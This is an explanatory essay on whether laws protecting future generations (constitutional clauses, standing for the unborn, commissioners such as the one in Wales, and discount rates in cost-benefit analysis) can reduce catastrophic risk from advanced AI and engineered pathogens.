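# Legal Protection of Future Generations as a Means of Reducing Catastrophic Technology Risk

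## Why use the law of future generations against catastrophic technology risk?

The legal protection of future generations is the use of law to look after the interests of people not yet born. Legislators and courts have developed it mainly for the environment, where the effects of a decision about a forest or the climate can outlast everyone who made it. Since about 2020, a small group of legal scholars has argued for applying the same law to catastrophic risk from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or harms people on a global scale. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Survivors could rebuild after a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world, but humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

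Many of these scholars start from longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a central moral concern today. Legal longtermism is the claim that law can and should protect people in the far future much more than it does. Someone could accept this legal claim without accepting all of longtermism, simply because they think their great-grandchildren are being treated unfairly.

The proposal has three main instruments. The first is a constitutional clause that gives future generations rights or places a duty on the state to protect them, as about two in five national constitutions already do. The second is standing, the right to bring a case before a court, which reformers want someone to be able to use on behalf of the unborn. The third is a proxy institution, a public body with a mandate to represent future people, such as the commissioner in Wales. International IDEA, an intergovernmental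 organisation that works on democracy, found in 2026 that most such bodies rely on advocacy and reporting and have little binding authority.

### Votes, courts and discount rates

Elected governments answer to people who can vote. If a government spends heavily now to prevent a disaster eighty years away, most of the people it saves cannot vote for it, and it may well lose the votes of the people who paid.

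Future generations also have little access to the courts. A claimant ordinarily has to show a personal injury, which people who don't exist yet can't do. A living person can sometimes sue over a future harm, but usually only if it would affect them personally.

Official cost-benefit analysis further weakens the position of future people. Before a US agency issues a major rule, it estimates the costs and benefits in dollars and discounts those that fall in later years, meaning it counts them for less. At a yearly discount rate r, a loss of L in t years has a present value of L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ.

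Discounted at 3% a year, a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years counts as about $52 billion today, because it is divided by 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19. At 7%, the divisor is about 868 and the loss counts as about $1.2 billion. An agency using the 7% rate would conclude that a $2 billion measure certain to prevent the loss costs more than it is worth. If the loss had only a 1% chance of happening, the most the agency could justify spending would be about $12 million.

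There is a respectable case for discounting future harms. *Comments for the Record*, the US think tank American Action Forum's response to a proposed change in the discount rates, says that the 3% rate officially represents society's preference for having things sooner, and the 7% rate the average pre-tax return on private capital. If $52 billion earns 3% a year for a century, it grows to $1 trillion, and the people alive then could have that money instead of the protection. That is a fair trade for a flooded harbour, but it makes no sense for extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money.

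The two rates come from Circular A-4, guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, the circular instructs agencies to use both rates and to consider domestic rather than global effects. So if an AI accident or an engineered virus killed people in every country, an agency following the circular would count only the American deaths.

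OMB rewrote the circular in November 2023, dropping the 7% rate and starting from 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the default rates fell gradually for later effects, reaching 1.1% for those in 2164 to 2172. Even at a constant 2%, the trillion-dollar loss counts as about $138 billion, more than a hundred times its value at 7%.

President Trump ordered OMB to revoke that version in Executive Order 14192, and OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. US regulators are therefore back to discount rates of 3% and 7%. To track savings from deregulation under the same order, OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, uses only the 7% rate, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental data, reports that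 experts have raised a legal objection to the revocation, based on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act.

### The 2021 research agenda

The Legal Priorities Project tried to turn these gaps into a field of research. It grew out of a Harvard Law School group for effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* dates its founding to 2020. In January 2021, ten of its researchers and affiliates (Winter, Schuett and colleagues) published *Legal Priorities Research*, the agenda that most later work on legal longtermism builds on or reacts to.

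Law professors mostly write about topics that come up in their training, courts or journals. The agenda's opening part argues that choosing deliberately among causes is important and that legal research neglects it. Christoph Winter, the project's founding director, said on the podcast Hear This Idea that scholars should use first principles and evidence to choose research questions (*Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, 2021). The project looked for problems that matter a great deal, that few others work on, and on which legal research could make progress. It considered nuclear security, for example, but doubted that it was as neglected as the other candidates.

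This method led to four focus areas: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. Meta-research here means research on how legal scholars should set priorities, such as whether to work on international, comparative or national law. Space governance and animal law also fit the method, but the project had not yet compared them precisely with the other areas.

The US National Academies later reprinted the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and biological risk in a briefing packet for a webinar, *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023). In the introduction, Winter and his co-authors base their case on the claim that technology has, for the first time, made the existence of future people depend on people now alive. Nuclear weapons were the first man-made threat of this kind, and COVID-19 showed how poorly institutions cope even with a lesser one.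 Scientists decoded the virus's genome within days, but most national and international institutions still could not contain it. Winter and his co-authors observe that present political and economic systems give future people's interests no representation, and conclude that this "calls for fundamental legal change."

That is a bold sentence, but a general one. The introduction does not specify the change.

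The agenda is more specific about the danger of AI than about how to reduce it. It follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining existential risk as an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and Robert Wiblin's estimate of a 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe. According to the agenda, these estimates should be treated with caution but are high enough to justify taking the risk seriously. It also notes that little legal research deals with the long-term effects of AI.

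They sort the dangers by cause:

- In an accident, an AI system does harm that nobody intended. Law could make developers adopt technical safety methods, or slow development until systems meet a safety standard. Beyond that the authors mostly ask. Would European rules spread across the world, or would countries compete to have the weakest ones? Does liability work against an accident that might leave no one to sue? Does existing criminal law, such as section 221 of the German Criminal Code, already punish someone who raises such a risk?
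- Misuse covers terrorists with AI weapons, and also an authoritarian government that uses AI surveillance to suppress opposition for good. Here they ask whether the law should restrict dangerous scientific knowledge, and whether constitutions would permit that.
- Structural risks arise when AI destabilises its surroundings. A system that could locate an enemy's retaliatory weapons would upset nuclear deterrence, and companies or states in a race might skimp on safety to win it. The authors mention audits, certification and contractual promises as possible checks.

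Nearly all of these are questions, not demands, but they suggest that the project works on AI for the sake of future people and looks to fairly ordinary law for the tools. The questions concern regulators, liability, criminal law, treaties and audits. The discussion of existential risk from AI includes no question about whether a clause for future generations, a lawsuit on behalf of the unborn or a commissioner would make AI safer. Constitutional law appears only as a limit on what a government may do to restrict research or watch its citizens.

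### The administrative route, and a change of name

In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project turned to cost-benefit analysis, running a writing competition on how to make it account for existential and catastrophic risks. The judges included a retired OIRA branch chief. The project's report on 2022 lists six prizes of $2,500 to $30,000. Alasdair Phillips-Robins won first prize for *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*. Second prizes went to Daniel Farber for *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* and Michael Livermore for *Catastrophic risk review*.

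All three papers address how federal agencies assess danger before they act. Phillips-Robins's entry drew directly on a fellowship at the project, in which he had explored ways to represent future generations in US democracy. This administrative route is attractive because it needs no constitutional amendment and no plaintiff. An agency that has to analyse a one-in-a-thousand disaster properly will protect future people even if no statute mentions them.

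The 2023 circular improved the treatment of the far future more than any court had, but its weakness was that it could easily be reversed. It applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and within a year a new president's budget office had withdrawn what the previous president's had written. Congress voted on neither the circular nor its withdrawal. This gives anyone who wants protection to last a century a reason to prefer a constitution, which is much harder to change.

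In its report on 2022, the project still described its mission as reducing existential risk and promoting the flourishing of future generations, but it told supporters that AI risk would become more central in 2023. After that report, and so no earlier than 2023, it became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* does not date the change, but it explains that the staff had explored subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design and become convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of the time. They also saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on it.

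In 2026 LawAI describes itself as an independent think tank that wants to promote security, welfare and the rule of law, and its description does not mention future generations. One team advises on US law and policy, and another works on the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. A third, Legal Frontiers, develops longer-range ideas such as "Law-Following AI", the proposal that developers build AI agents to obey the law.

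The founders say they turned to AI because it is important and under-researched. They do not report that clauses or commissioners failed, so their change of focus does not show that they gave up on the older idea. But the organisation that did most to connect the two subjects now works on AI without the vocabulary of future generations, which suggests that the vocabulary is optional.

### Would protecting the living be enough?

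A technological catastrophe in the near future would kill people who are alive today. They can vote and sue, and most of them already have a legal right to life. Why, then, use the law of future generations to reduce the risk?

This objection is strongest for the risks that frighten people most. If Ord's 10% estimate is roughly right, most of today's children have a large personal stake in AI safety, so a government that believed the estimate would have ample reason to act even if it cared only about its living citizens. Governments hold back because they doubt the estimate, object to the cost, or fear falling behind a rival, and a clause about future generations removes none of these obstacles.

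Longtermists reply that counting future people makes little difference to the response to a 10% risk but an enormous difference to the response to a remote one. With roughly 8 billion people alive, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 living people in expectation (8 billion multiplied by one in a million). If future people outnumber the living by a thousand to one and each counts equally, the same measure also saves 8 million future people in expectation. If it lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves 8 living people, which would not justify much expense, and 8,000 future people.

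The arithmetic is correct, but applying it takes more than a law that mentions future generations. It requires counting people who never come to exist as a loss on a par with deaths, which philosophers dispute. A law protecting future generations is most naturally read as a promise that the people who will live should inherit clean rivers and a stable climate. Extinction leaves nobody to hold that right or complain of its breach, so a court could decide that the law does not cover the worst outcome. The arithmetic also sets no limit on precaution. If the sum includes enough future people, a one-in-a-trillion danger could justify almost any restriction, even though nobody can tell such a danger from a one-in-a-billion one.

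Discounting weakens the reply even more. At a yearly discount rate r, a constant annual loss that continues forever has a present value of 1/r times the annual loss. That is about 33 years' worth of losses at 3%, and about 14 at 7%. An agency could count every person who will ever live and still, at 3%, value the entire human future at about 33 years of the present, a period most people alive today can expect to live through. Under current US rates, legal recognition of future people would therefore change a cost-benefit analysis very little unless the rates also changed.

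The objection is much weaker against harms that don't kill everyone. One example is the surveillance state in the agenda's discussion of misuse, in which AI lets a government suppress opposition permanently. Living people would lose their freedom for the rest of their lives, and their rights give them grounds to resist. But some of them might trade that freedom for safety or prosperity, and the law generally lets people accept a bad bargain for themselves. Their descendants would be bound by it for as long as the regime lasted, without having had a chance to refuse. No existing right of a living person covers that loss, and the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or astronomical numbers of people.

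## Can constitutional clauses and courts protect people not yet born?

Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, reviewed every national constitution, past and present, and found that the number mentioning future generations had grown from a handful to 81 of 196, or 41%, by 2021. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, incorrectly cite the same study for "more than half" of the world's constitutions. The share is more than half in the European Union, where JESC (2025), a Jesuit research centre in Brussels, found such mentions in the constitutions of 15 of 27 member states.

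Until 1989, most of these references sat in preambles, next to words like "liberty" and "justice". After 1990, according to Araujo and Koessler's summary for the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2022), drafters began to write about needs, protection and responsibility, and most references today place a duty on the state. Much of the growth in references came from Africa, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where countries wrote new constitutions late in the twentieth century and borrowed from international treaties. So the 41% may reflect how recently countries rewrote their constitutions, as well as how much they care about their descendants.

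The clauses deal with the environment, natural resources, societal values and public finance, but not technology. A lawyer might fit an engineered pathogen under the environment, but AI is much harder to fit under any of these themes.

### Four strengths of clause

Averchenkova and colleagues sort the clauses by legal strength and give an example of each:

- Symbolic: the preamble to Kenya's 2010 constitution calls the environment a heritage that the people are "determined to sustain" for future generations. Judges may use it to interpret other articles, but it orders nobody to do anything.
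- Directive principle: Malawi's 1994 constitution lists goals that the state should pursue progressively through policy and legislation. One is to "accord full recognition to the rights of future generations" by protecting the environment.
- State duty: under Article 67 of the Dominican Republic's 2015 constitution, preventing contamination and protecting the environment for present and future generations are "duties of the State".
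- Right: Article 33 of Bolivia's 2009 constitution gives everyone a right to a healthy environment, and extends its exercise to individuals and groups of present and future generations.

The Dominican clause is stronger than Malawi's because it imposes an obligation, even though Malawi's contains the word "rights" and the Dominican one, as quoted, does not. Rules on who may go to court can also be more useful than a grand declaration. Article 70 of the Kenyan constitution lets a person sue when someone is likely to violate the right to a clean environment, without having to prove that anyone has suffered a loss.

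Strongly worded constitutional clauses had produced few results by 2022. Araujo and Koessler reported on Verfassungsblog that no court had yet enforced a clause explicitly recognizing future generations as rights holders. Brazil came close when a Supreme Court justice gave the government 60 days to produce a plan against deforestation, referring several times to the rights of future generations, but another justice then paused the case.

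### The German climate decision

Germany has gone further, although its constitution imposes only a duty on the state. Article 20a of the constitution, the Basic Law, obliges the state to protect "the natural foundations of life", mindful of its responsibility toward future generations. In 2019 parliament passed a Climate Change Act that required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. The Act left the limits for later years to a government ordinance due in 2025. Four groups of claimants challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court, and most of them won in part in the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021).

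All the successful claimants were alive, and some were children. The court noted that they were not asserting the rights of unborn people or future generations, "neither of whom enjoy subjective fundamental rights", meaning rights that a holder can enforce personally. It did not let two environmental associations sue as "advocates of nature". The living claimants could sue before any harm occurred because CO2 emissions are practically irreversible and a lawsuit might be pointless by 2031. They could also sue even though almost everyone in Germany was in the same position.

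Their most obvious argument, that the state had breached its duty to protect life and health, failed. The court finds such a breach only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are manifestly unsuitable, completely inadequate or significantly short of the goal. The judges found no breach because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate act, and could soften the effects of warming with better flood protection and cooler cities.

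The court then turned to Article 20a. Nobody can bring a constitutional complaint on this article alone, but the court held that it binds parliament and that judges can enforce it. The court reasoned that the constitution limits what today's majority may decide because future generations have no say in those decisions, which is very close to the longtermist complaint about elections. Parliament had also made the duty specific by writing the Paris target of limiting warming to well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, into the Act, and the court held parliament to that target.

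Warming rises roughly in line with the total CO2 that people have emitted, so a temperature target can be converted into an emissions budget. Germany's environmental advisory council calculated a national budget of 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards, based on a 67% chance of staying below 1.75°C and the country's 1.1% share of world population. The Act allowed a little over 6 gigatonnes by 2030, and the remainder would "barely last for a further year".

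Even so, the court found no breach of Article 20a. The UN's climate science panel had put the worldwide carbon budget for 1.5°C at 420 gigatonnes, but uncertainty about how the climate responds could move that figure by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. The judges therefore would not treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact limit, and on paper the Act did not exceed it.

The claimants won by relying on both Article 20a and their own freedom. Article 20a obliges Germany to become climate-neutral. If the country uses up its emissions budget by 2030, the constitution will require drastic cuts, which would restrict people's freedom because practically everything they do causes emissions. The generous limits set in 2019 therefore had an "advance interference-like effect" on the claimants' freedom after 2030. Like any interference with freedom, this had to be proportionate. The court held that it was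 not, because Parliament had pushed too much of the burden onto later years without planning for it.

This is an odd kind of victory, because the court protected young Germans less from climate change than from a future crackdown on emissions.

The court ordered a modest remedy. It kept the Act in force and gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to set out how the targets from 2031 would work, leaving the choice of targets to parliament. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 emissions cut to 65% and brought the climate neutrality target forward from 2050 to 2045.

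### Norway and the United States

Courts elsewhere have been much more cautious. Article 112 of the Norwegian constitution gives every person a right to a healthy environment and provides for long-term management of natural resources to preserve this right for future generations. Environmental groups used it to challenge oil licences in the Barents Sea, but the Supreme Court let the licences stand in 2020. The court agreed that the article is "not merely a declaration of principle", but it added, as Verfassungsblog reports, that "the threshold is very high". Judges may set aside a decision of parliament only if parliament has grossly neglected its duty.

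The US constitution has no environmental clause, so the claimants in *Juliana v. United States* had to rely on general rights. According to Dugger (2018), 21 young people sued the government in 2015, invoking equal protection and due process. "Future generations" joined them as a plaintiff, with the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals dismissed the case for lack of standing, by two votes to one.

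*Juliana v. United States* failed because standing in a US federal court requires an injury that the court can remedy, and the majority held that judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The harm was not ruled too remote in time. The judges accepted that some of the young people had suffered real injuries and that government policy had plausibly contributed to them. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed *Lighthiser v. Trump*, a later youth suit against the Trump administration's fossil fuel policy that Fortune (2025) covered before its first hearing, for the same reason.

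The German judges cited the *Juliana* ruling with approval on the point that a state cannot use other countries' emissions as an excuse. The two cases differed most over the remedy. The German court gave parliament a deadline and left the content to politicians, whereas the young American plaintiffs wanted judges to oversee it as well.

### The 2025 advisory opinions

Two international courts published advisory opinions on climate change in July 2025. National courts take such opinions seriously, although they are not binding as judgments are.

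The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate, and held that the collective side of this right protects the shared interest of present and future generations, and of other species, in a liveable climate system. The International Court of Justice was more careful. It held that states must have due regard for the interests of future generations when they carry out their climate obligations, but it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules and did not declare that unborn people hold rights.

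The second approach offers little for AI by itself, because a principle that helps judges interpret duties is useful only where a duty already exists. The duties before the International Court concerned the climate, the environment and human rights, so a legal argument about AI would have to start from human rights.

### Can people who don't exist have rights?

A right normally belongs to somebody, and a court can't identify a person who doesn't exist yet, ask what she wants or decide which of her interests should give way to someone else's. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*, a law journal article, argues on these grounds that talk of future generations' rights is neither necessary nor effective against climate change, and that it may distract from what people owe one another now. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies also change who meets whom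 and when they have children, so a person born in 2120 under a reckless policy would probably never have existed under a careful one. This makes it hard to say that the reckless policy violated her rights.

The usual reply is that the state can have a duty without anyone holding a matching right. Such duties are ordinary. Article 20a, for example, protects animals in the same sentence as the natural foundations of life, though no animal can sue. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 2021, holding that the duty to protect life can extend to future generations even though they do not yet have rights. This reply also makes Parfit's puzzle much less of a problem, since a duty to leave behind a liveable world doesn't depend on who will inhabit it.

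The reply works philosophically, but it doesn't settle who can bring the case. The German judges conceded that Article 20a "would obviously have greater impact" if individuals could sue on it directly. Currently, a living person has to show that their own rights are at stake, and future generations are protected only indirectly, through that person's claim.

The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* counts this as an advantage, because protecting the rights that living people will want to exercise later avoids the puzzles about the unborn. The post questions whether the rights of future generations are needed at all. That is a fair question for climate change, since today's children will live through much of the damage. The argument is less convincing for harms that begin after everyone now alive has died, such as a leak from a waste store in 300 years.

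Courts could close this gap by letting living people represent those not yet born. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. But the ruling only let the case proceed and did not cancel any licences.

### An imaginary lawsuit over advanced AI

Nobody appears to have sued over AI on behalf of future generations or proposed a constitutional clause to protect them from it. Existing lawsuits are based on the interests of people alive now. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a Hawaii case says he wants to make OpenAI follow safety standards it has publicly endorsed. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes suits based on product liability and consumer protection, including a wrongful death case the organization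 filed in 2024 against the chatbot company Character.AI.

Suppose a 20-year-old student in Leipzig asks the German Constitutional Court to order tighter control of the most capable AI systems. Germany is a good place to try, partly because of the climate decision and partly because its judges have already dealt with a claim that a machine would destroy the world. In Federal Constitutional Court (2010), a German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press for lower energies at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. She feared that it would create black holes and the Earth might have less than five years left. The court refused to take the case, and *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the judges found she could not coherently explain how the disaster would happen. However, the order contains rules that would help a better-prepared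 claimant.

The student can sue on her own behalf because an AI catastrophe would threaten her own life, just as the climate claimants were defending their own freedom. European law is a bigger obstacle. The court could review the Climate Change Act because European law left Germany enough discretion, but the EU's AI Act already regulates the largest models directly, so the German parliament may have little room to add rules of its own.

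The student would find it harder to choose which interest to invoke, because the freedom argument that won the climate case is difficult to copy. She could argue that lax rules now will lead to panicked restrictions later. In the climate case, though, Article 20a made the later cuts a legal necessity, and someone would have to forgo every tonne that was emitted early. The Basic Law contains no comparable goal for AI, and a company that trains a dangerous model today doesn't use up a fixed allowance. She would have to rely on the duty to protect life, the argument on which the climate claimants lost. Invoking future generations would strengthen that argument somewhat, since the court said in its 2021 order that this duty can cover them, especially where a process is irreversible.

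She would then have to show that the danger is real. The collider order makes this easier because it holds that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that obliges the state to act. If a scientific project could cause apocalyptic harm, current science must practically rule it out. Where experts seriously discuss such a possibility, the state must take suitable precautions. Isolated warnings and purely hypothetical chains of events don't count. The woman in Zurich failed because most physicists considered her scenario refuted, and the few dissenters claimed only that nobody had disproved it.

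The evidence on AI is much stronger than that. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The government would answer that estimates like Toby Ord's 10% are personal judgements that other experts reject. The climate claimants had a physical relationship between emissions and temperature, with known margins of error, and even their figure was too uncertain to prove a breach of Article 20a. But the student only has to show a scientifically discussed possibility, and she probably could.

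The student's case is most likely to fail on the standard of review. German judges check whether the government has weighed the tenable scientific findings responsibly, and whether its protective measures are absent, unsuitable or far too weak. They don't settle scientific disputes themselves. The government would point to the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The student could reply that these rules fall far short of practically excluding a catastrophe. She would have a point, since the two tests can lead to different results. But the stricter test, which requires practically excluding a catastrophe, comes from a three-judge panel's order rejecting a hopeless complaint. When the full Senate cited that order in 2021, it found that the Paris Agreement and a climate act were enough to answer the charge that Germany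 was ignoring an existential threat.

Germany's limited influence would count against her too. The country produces about 2% of the world's CO2, and each tonne it avoids helps a little, but banning every risky training run on its territory would barely reduce the danger from a model built in California or China. The collider's American opponents faced a similar difficulty when, as the blog Conflict of Laws reports, they sued US agencies as well as CERN, which runs the machine. The Ninth Circuit rejected their case in 2010, finding their fear speculative and noting that the US government didn't control CERN. A German court could at most add an order to pursue international rules, as it did in general terms for the climate.

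If the student won anyway, the order would probably be procedural. The court could require the government to investigate the danger properly, or give parliament a deadline for explaining how it will tighten the rules as AI systems become more capable. It could hardly set a limit on computing power and check whether the country had exceeded it, because nobody knows how much risk comes with a given amount of computation. The AI Act presumes a systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but this threshold only triggers extra obligations.

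Parliament could give the courts a better number by fixing a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Aviation regulators use a similar limit of about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. But engineers can test aircraft parts until they break, and they have decades of accident records. No comparable record exists for the loss of control over an advanced AI system, so a court would again have to choose between experts.

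## What can a commissioner or ombudsperson for future generations do?

A commissioner can object to a plan while ministers are still drafting it, without needing an injured claimant, whereas a court usually hears about a bad decision after the government has made it, and only if somebody sues. This is the main attraction of proxy institutions, but few of them have much access to the drafting.

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House rates as free and found 25 bodies representing future generations, the earliest dating from 1993. Sixteen still exist, 14 of them in Europe. To count, a body needed staff, regular access to government or parliament, and a remit that ran across policy areas, so a climate council or an AI regulator would not qualify.

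### Choices for the founders

A commissioner's mandate can be wide or narrow. Israel's law listed subjects for its commissioner that included the environment, health, science and technology, and a 2004 parliamentary document mentioned genetic engineering as a possible subject to look into. The Welsh commissioner promotes seven broad well-being goals. A wide mandate lets an office take up a danger that nobody foresaw when parliament passed the law, but it also lets the office neglect that danger for years in favour of more familiar work.

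Rose sorts the bodies by who sits on them. Nine were independent guardians, usually experts who could not hold political office while serving. Six were internal bodies of politicians or officials, such as a council of German MPs that checks whether ministries have assessed the long-term effects of their bills. Ten were councils with seats for business, trade unions, environmental groups and scientists. The guardians had the strongest legal basis on average, and the most powerful bodies were all guardians. But only four of the nine guardians survive, compared with four of the six internal bodies and eight of the ten councils.

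How a commissioner is appointed matters because a government can choose one who won't challenge it. Israel made this hard by requiring a public committee to nominate at least two candidates. They needed relevant degrees and five years' experience, and could not have been politically active in the previous two years. The speaker of parliament then made the appointment with the agreement of a parliamentary committee. In Wales, the first minister appoints the commissioner who monitors the Welsh government.

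Almost all the bodies can speak in public, give advice and make recommendations. Rose calls a power "hard" if the people it is used on can't simply ignore it. His examples are a veto that suspends a bill, a right to go to court, and a recommendation that the government must answer in writing. Only four of the 25 bodies had a hard power. Averchenkova and colleagues take his findings to mean that Wales has the only working body with hard powers, but Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development also fits his definition, since the Belgian government must give reasons when it rejects the council's advice. A duty to reply is a mild hard power, however, and none of the surviving bodies in Rose's comparison can suspend a bill or sue in its own right.

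Most of these bodies also have no access when politicians decide on a policy, though they can raise a problem beforehand and complain about the result afterward. All of them can try to put a subject on the political agenda, and most have some role once officials are carrying out a policy. Fewer than half take part in drafting policy, and only the Israeli commissioner had access at the adoption stage.

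### Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its commissioner in 2001. The commissioner could examine any bill, appear before the relevant committee, and use a suspensive veto, which delays a bill without defeating it. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, was the only person to hold the post. He began with the pension system and went on to drinking water, air quality, preventive healthcare and the coastline. He aimed to leave later generations the widest possible range of choices rather than guess what they would want. His mandate named technology, but the initiatives Rose lists all concern more conventional subjects.

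Critics found the office too intrusive and objected to its public funding. Rose and Averchenkova and colleagues both date its end to 2005, when the post fell vacant and nobody filled it, though the law that created it stayed in force. Leaving a post empty is a politically easy way to abolish a watchdog, because no politician has to vote against future generations.

Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, which operated from 2008 to 2011, was the only body in Rose's comparison that could take legal action. Rose attributes its end to political quarrels and changes of government. Since 2012, a deputy commissioner in Hungary's human rights office has represented future generations instead. The deputy can reach the government only through a superior, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.

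The first Hungarian office lost its constitutional protection, which should have been the best available, when the new government used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution.

### The Welsh model

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 places duties on public bodies and creates a commissioner to monitor them. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the Act applies to 55 public bodies, which must set objectives that work towards all seven well-being goals, including goals outside their usual business. They must also think long term, act to prevent problems and involve the public.

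The commissioner mostly advises and encourages. A person closely involved with the office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening." The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to review how a public body takes account of the long term and make recommendations. The body must then publish a response and, if it has not followed a recommendation, explain why. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, used this power twice. Her successor, Derek Walker, announced a section 20 review of energy policy in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

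Governments do sometimes drop projects that a commissioner opposes, however. In 2019 the Welsh Government abandoned a plan to spend £1.4 billion on a 22.5-kilometre extension of the M4 motorway that would have bypassed Newport. Howe had argued that the road was incompatible with the Act on environmental, financial and equity grounds, and that public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. The first minister publicly confirmed that the Act had been instrumental in the decision. That is good evidence of influence, but the first minister could have built the road over her objections.

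The office did this with an annual budget that never exceeded £1.8 million under Howe. The road would have cost nearly 780 times that amount.

Other results are harder to judge. *A year of impact powering change*, by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that Walker's team gave expert advice 492 times in 2025–26, and that public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half of the recommendations in his 2025 report. Every local public services board now assesses its climate risks, compared with half before that report. These are the office's own figures, and accepting a recommendation is much easier for a public body than carrying it out. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that, ten years after the Act, Walker was "frustrated at progress" and auditors warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change".

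Some of the people Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed feared that the Welsh election of May 2026 would cost the office its political support. The election brought in a government led by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. So far the office has survived, and the M4 extension remains unbuilt. In *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*, Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, welcomes the new government's early commitments on food, renewable energy and nature, which match his office's recommendations.

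### Too weak or too strong

Averchenkova and colleagues describe a recurring dilemma in the research on these bodies. Politicians can ignore a weak body, but they attack a strong one as undemocratic. Israel and Hungary are the standard examples.

The evidence for the dilemma is thin. Only two of Rose's 25 bodies could suspend a bill or sue, and both have closed. But seven of the other 23 have also closed, including the UK's Sustainable Development Commission and its Irish counterpart, both in 2011. Two cases are too few to prove that power leads to closure, and weakness clearly doesn't guarantee survival.

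There is a serious democratic objection to a commissioner for future generations. Voters can't remove the commissioner at an election, and the future people the commissioner speaks for can't correct a mistake. Those people will probably disagree with each other, as people do now. A parliament can compare an unelected central bank's record with its inflation target, but it has no similar test of whether a commissioner has understood the interests of people in 2150.

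A commissioner who held up a new AI system would probably cause more anger than one who delayed a pensions bill, because the commissioner would be blocking a product that many living people want over a risk that experts dispute.

One proposed remedy, drawn from climate law, would require ministers to consider the body's advice at critical stages of a policy and explain publicly why they had rejected it. Elected politicians would still make the final decision. Wales already has a version of this duty, but its weakness is that a government can reject the advice and still comply by justifying its refusal well. Several interviewees would also let the Welsh commissioner challenge decisions in court, and some suggested that parliament, rather than the government, should appoint the commissioner.

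Interviewees mentioned cross-party backing more often than any other protection. One thought the cause could appeal to the left as social justice, to the centre as effective government and to the right as long-term competitiveness. That may be true, but a statute cannot guarantee cross-party backing.

Researchers have also suggested citizens' panels, in which members of the public study a question in depth and give advice. A panel would address the complaint that a commissioner is a lone expert without public support. Wales held a national conversation in 2014, before it passed the Act, and people familiar with the office say this made the law difficult to reverse. Panels can make a commissioner more acceptable to today's voters, but they can't find out what the unborn want, because every panel member is already alive.

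### From data centres to AI models

In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards are in place (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). This looks like the first attempt by a future generations commissioner to restrain AI, but the reported reasons concern the buildings rather than the models that run in them. A countryside charity soon backed the pause, with the aim of getting a full assessment of the centres' collective environmental impact (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

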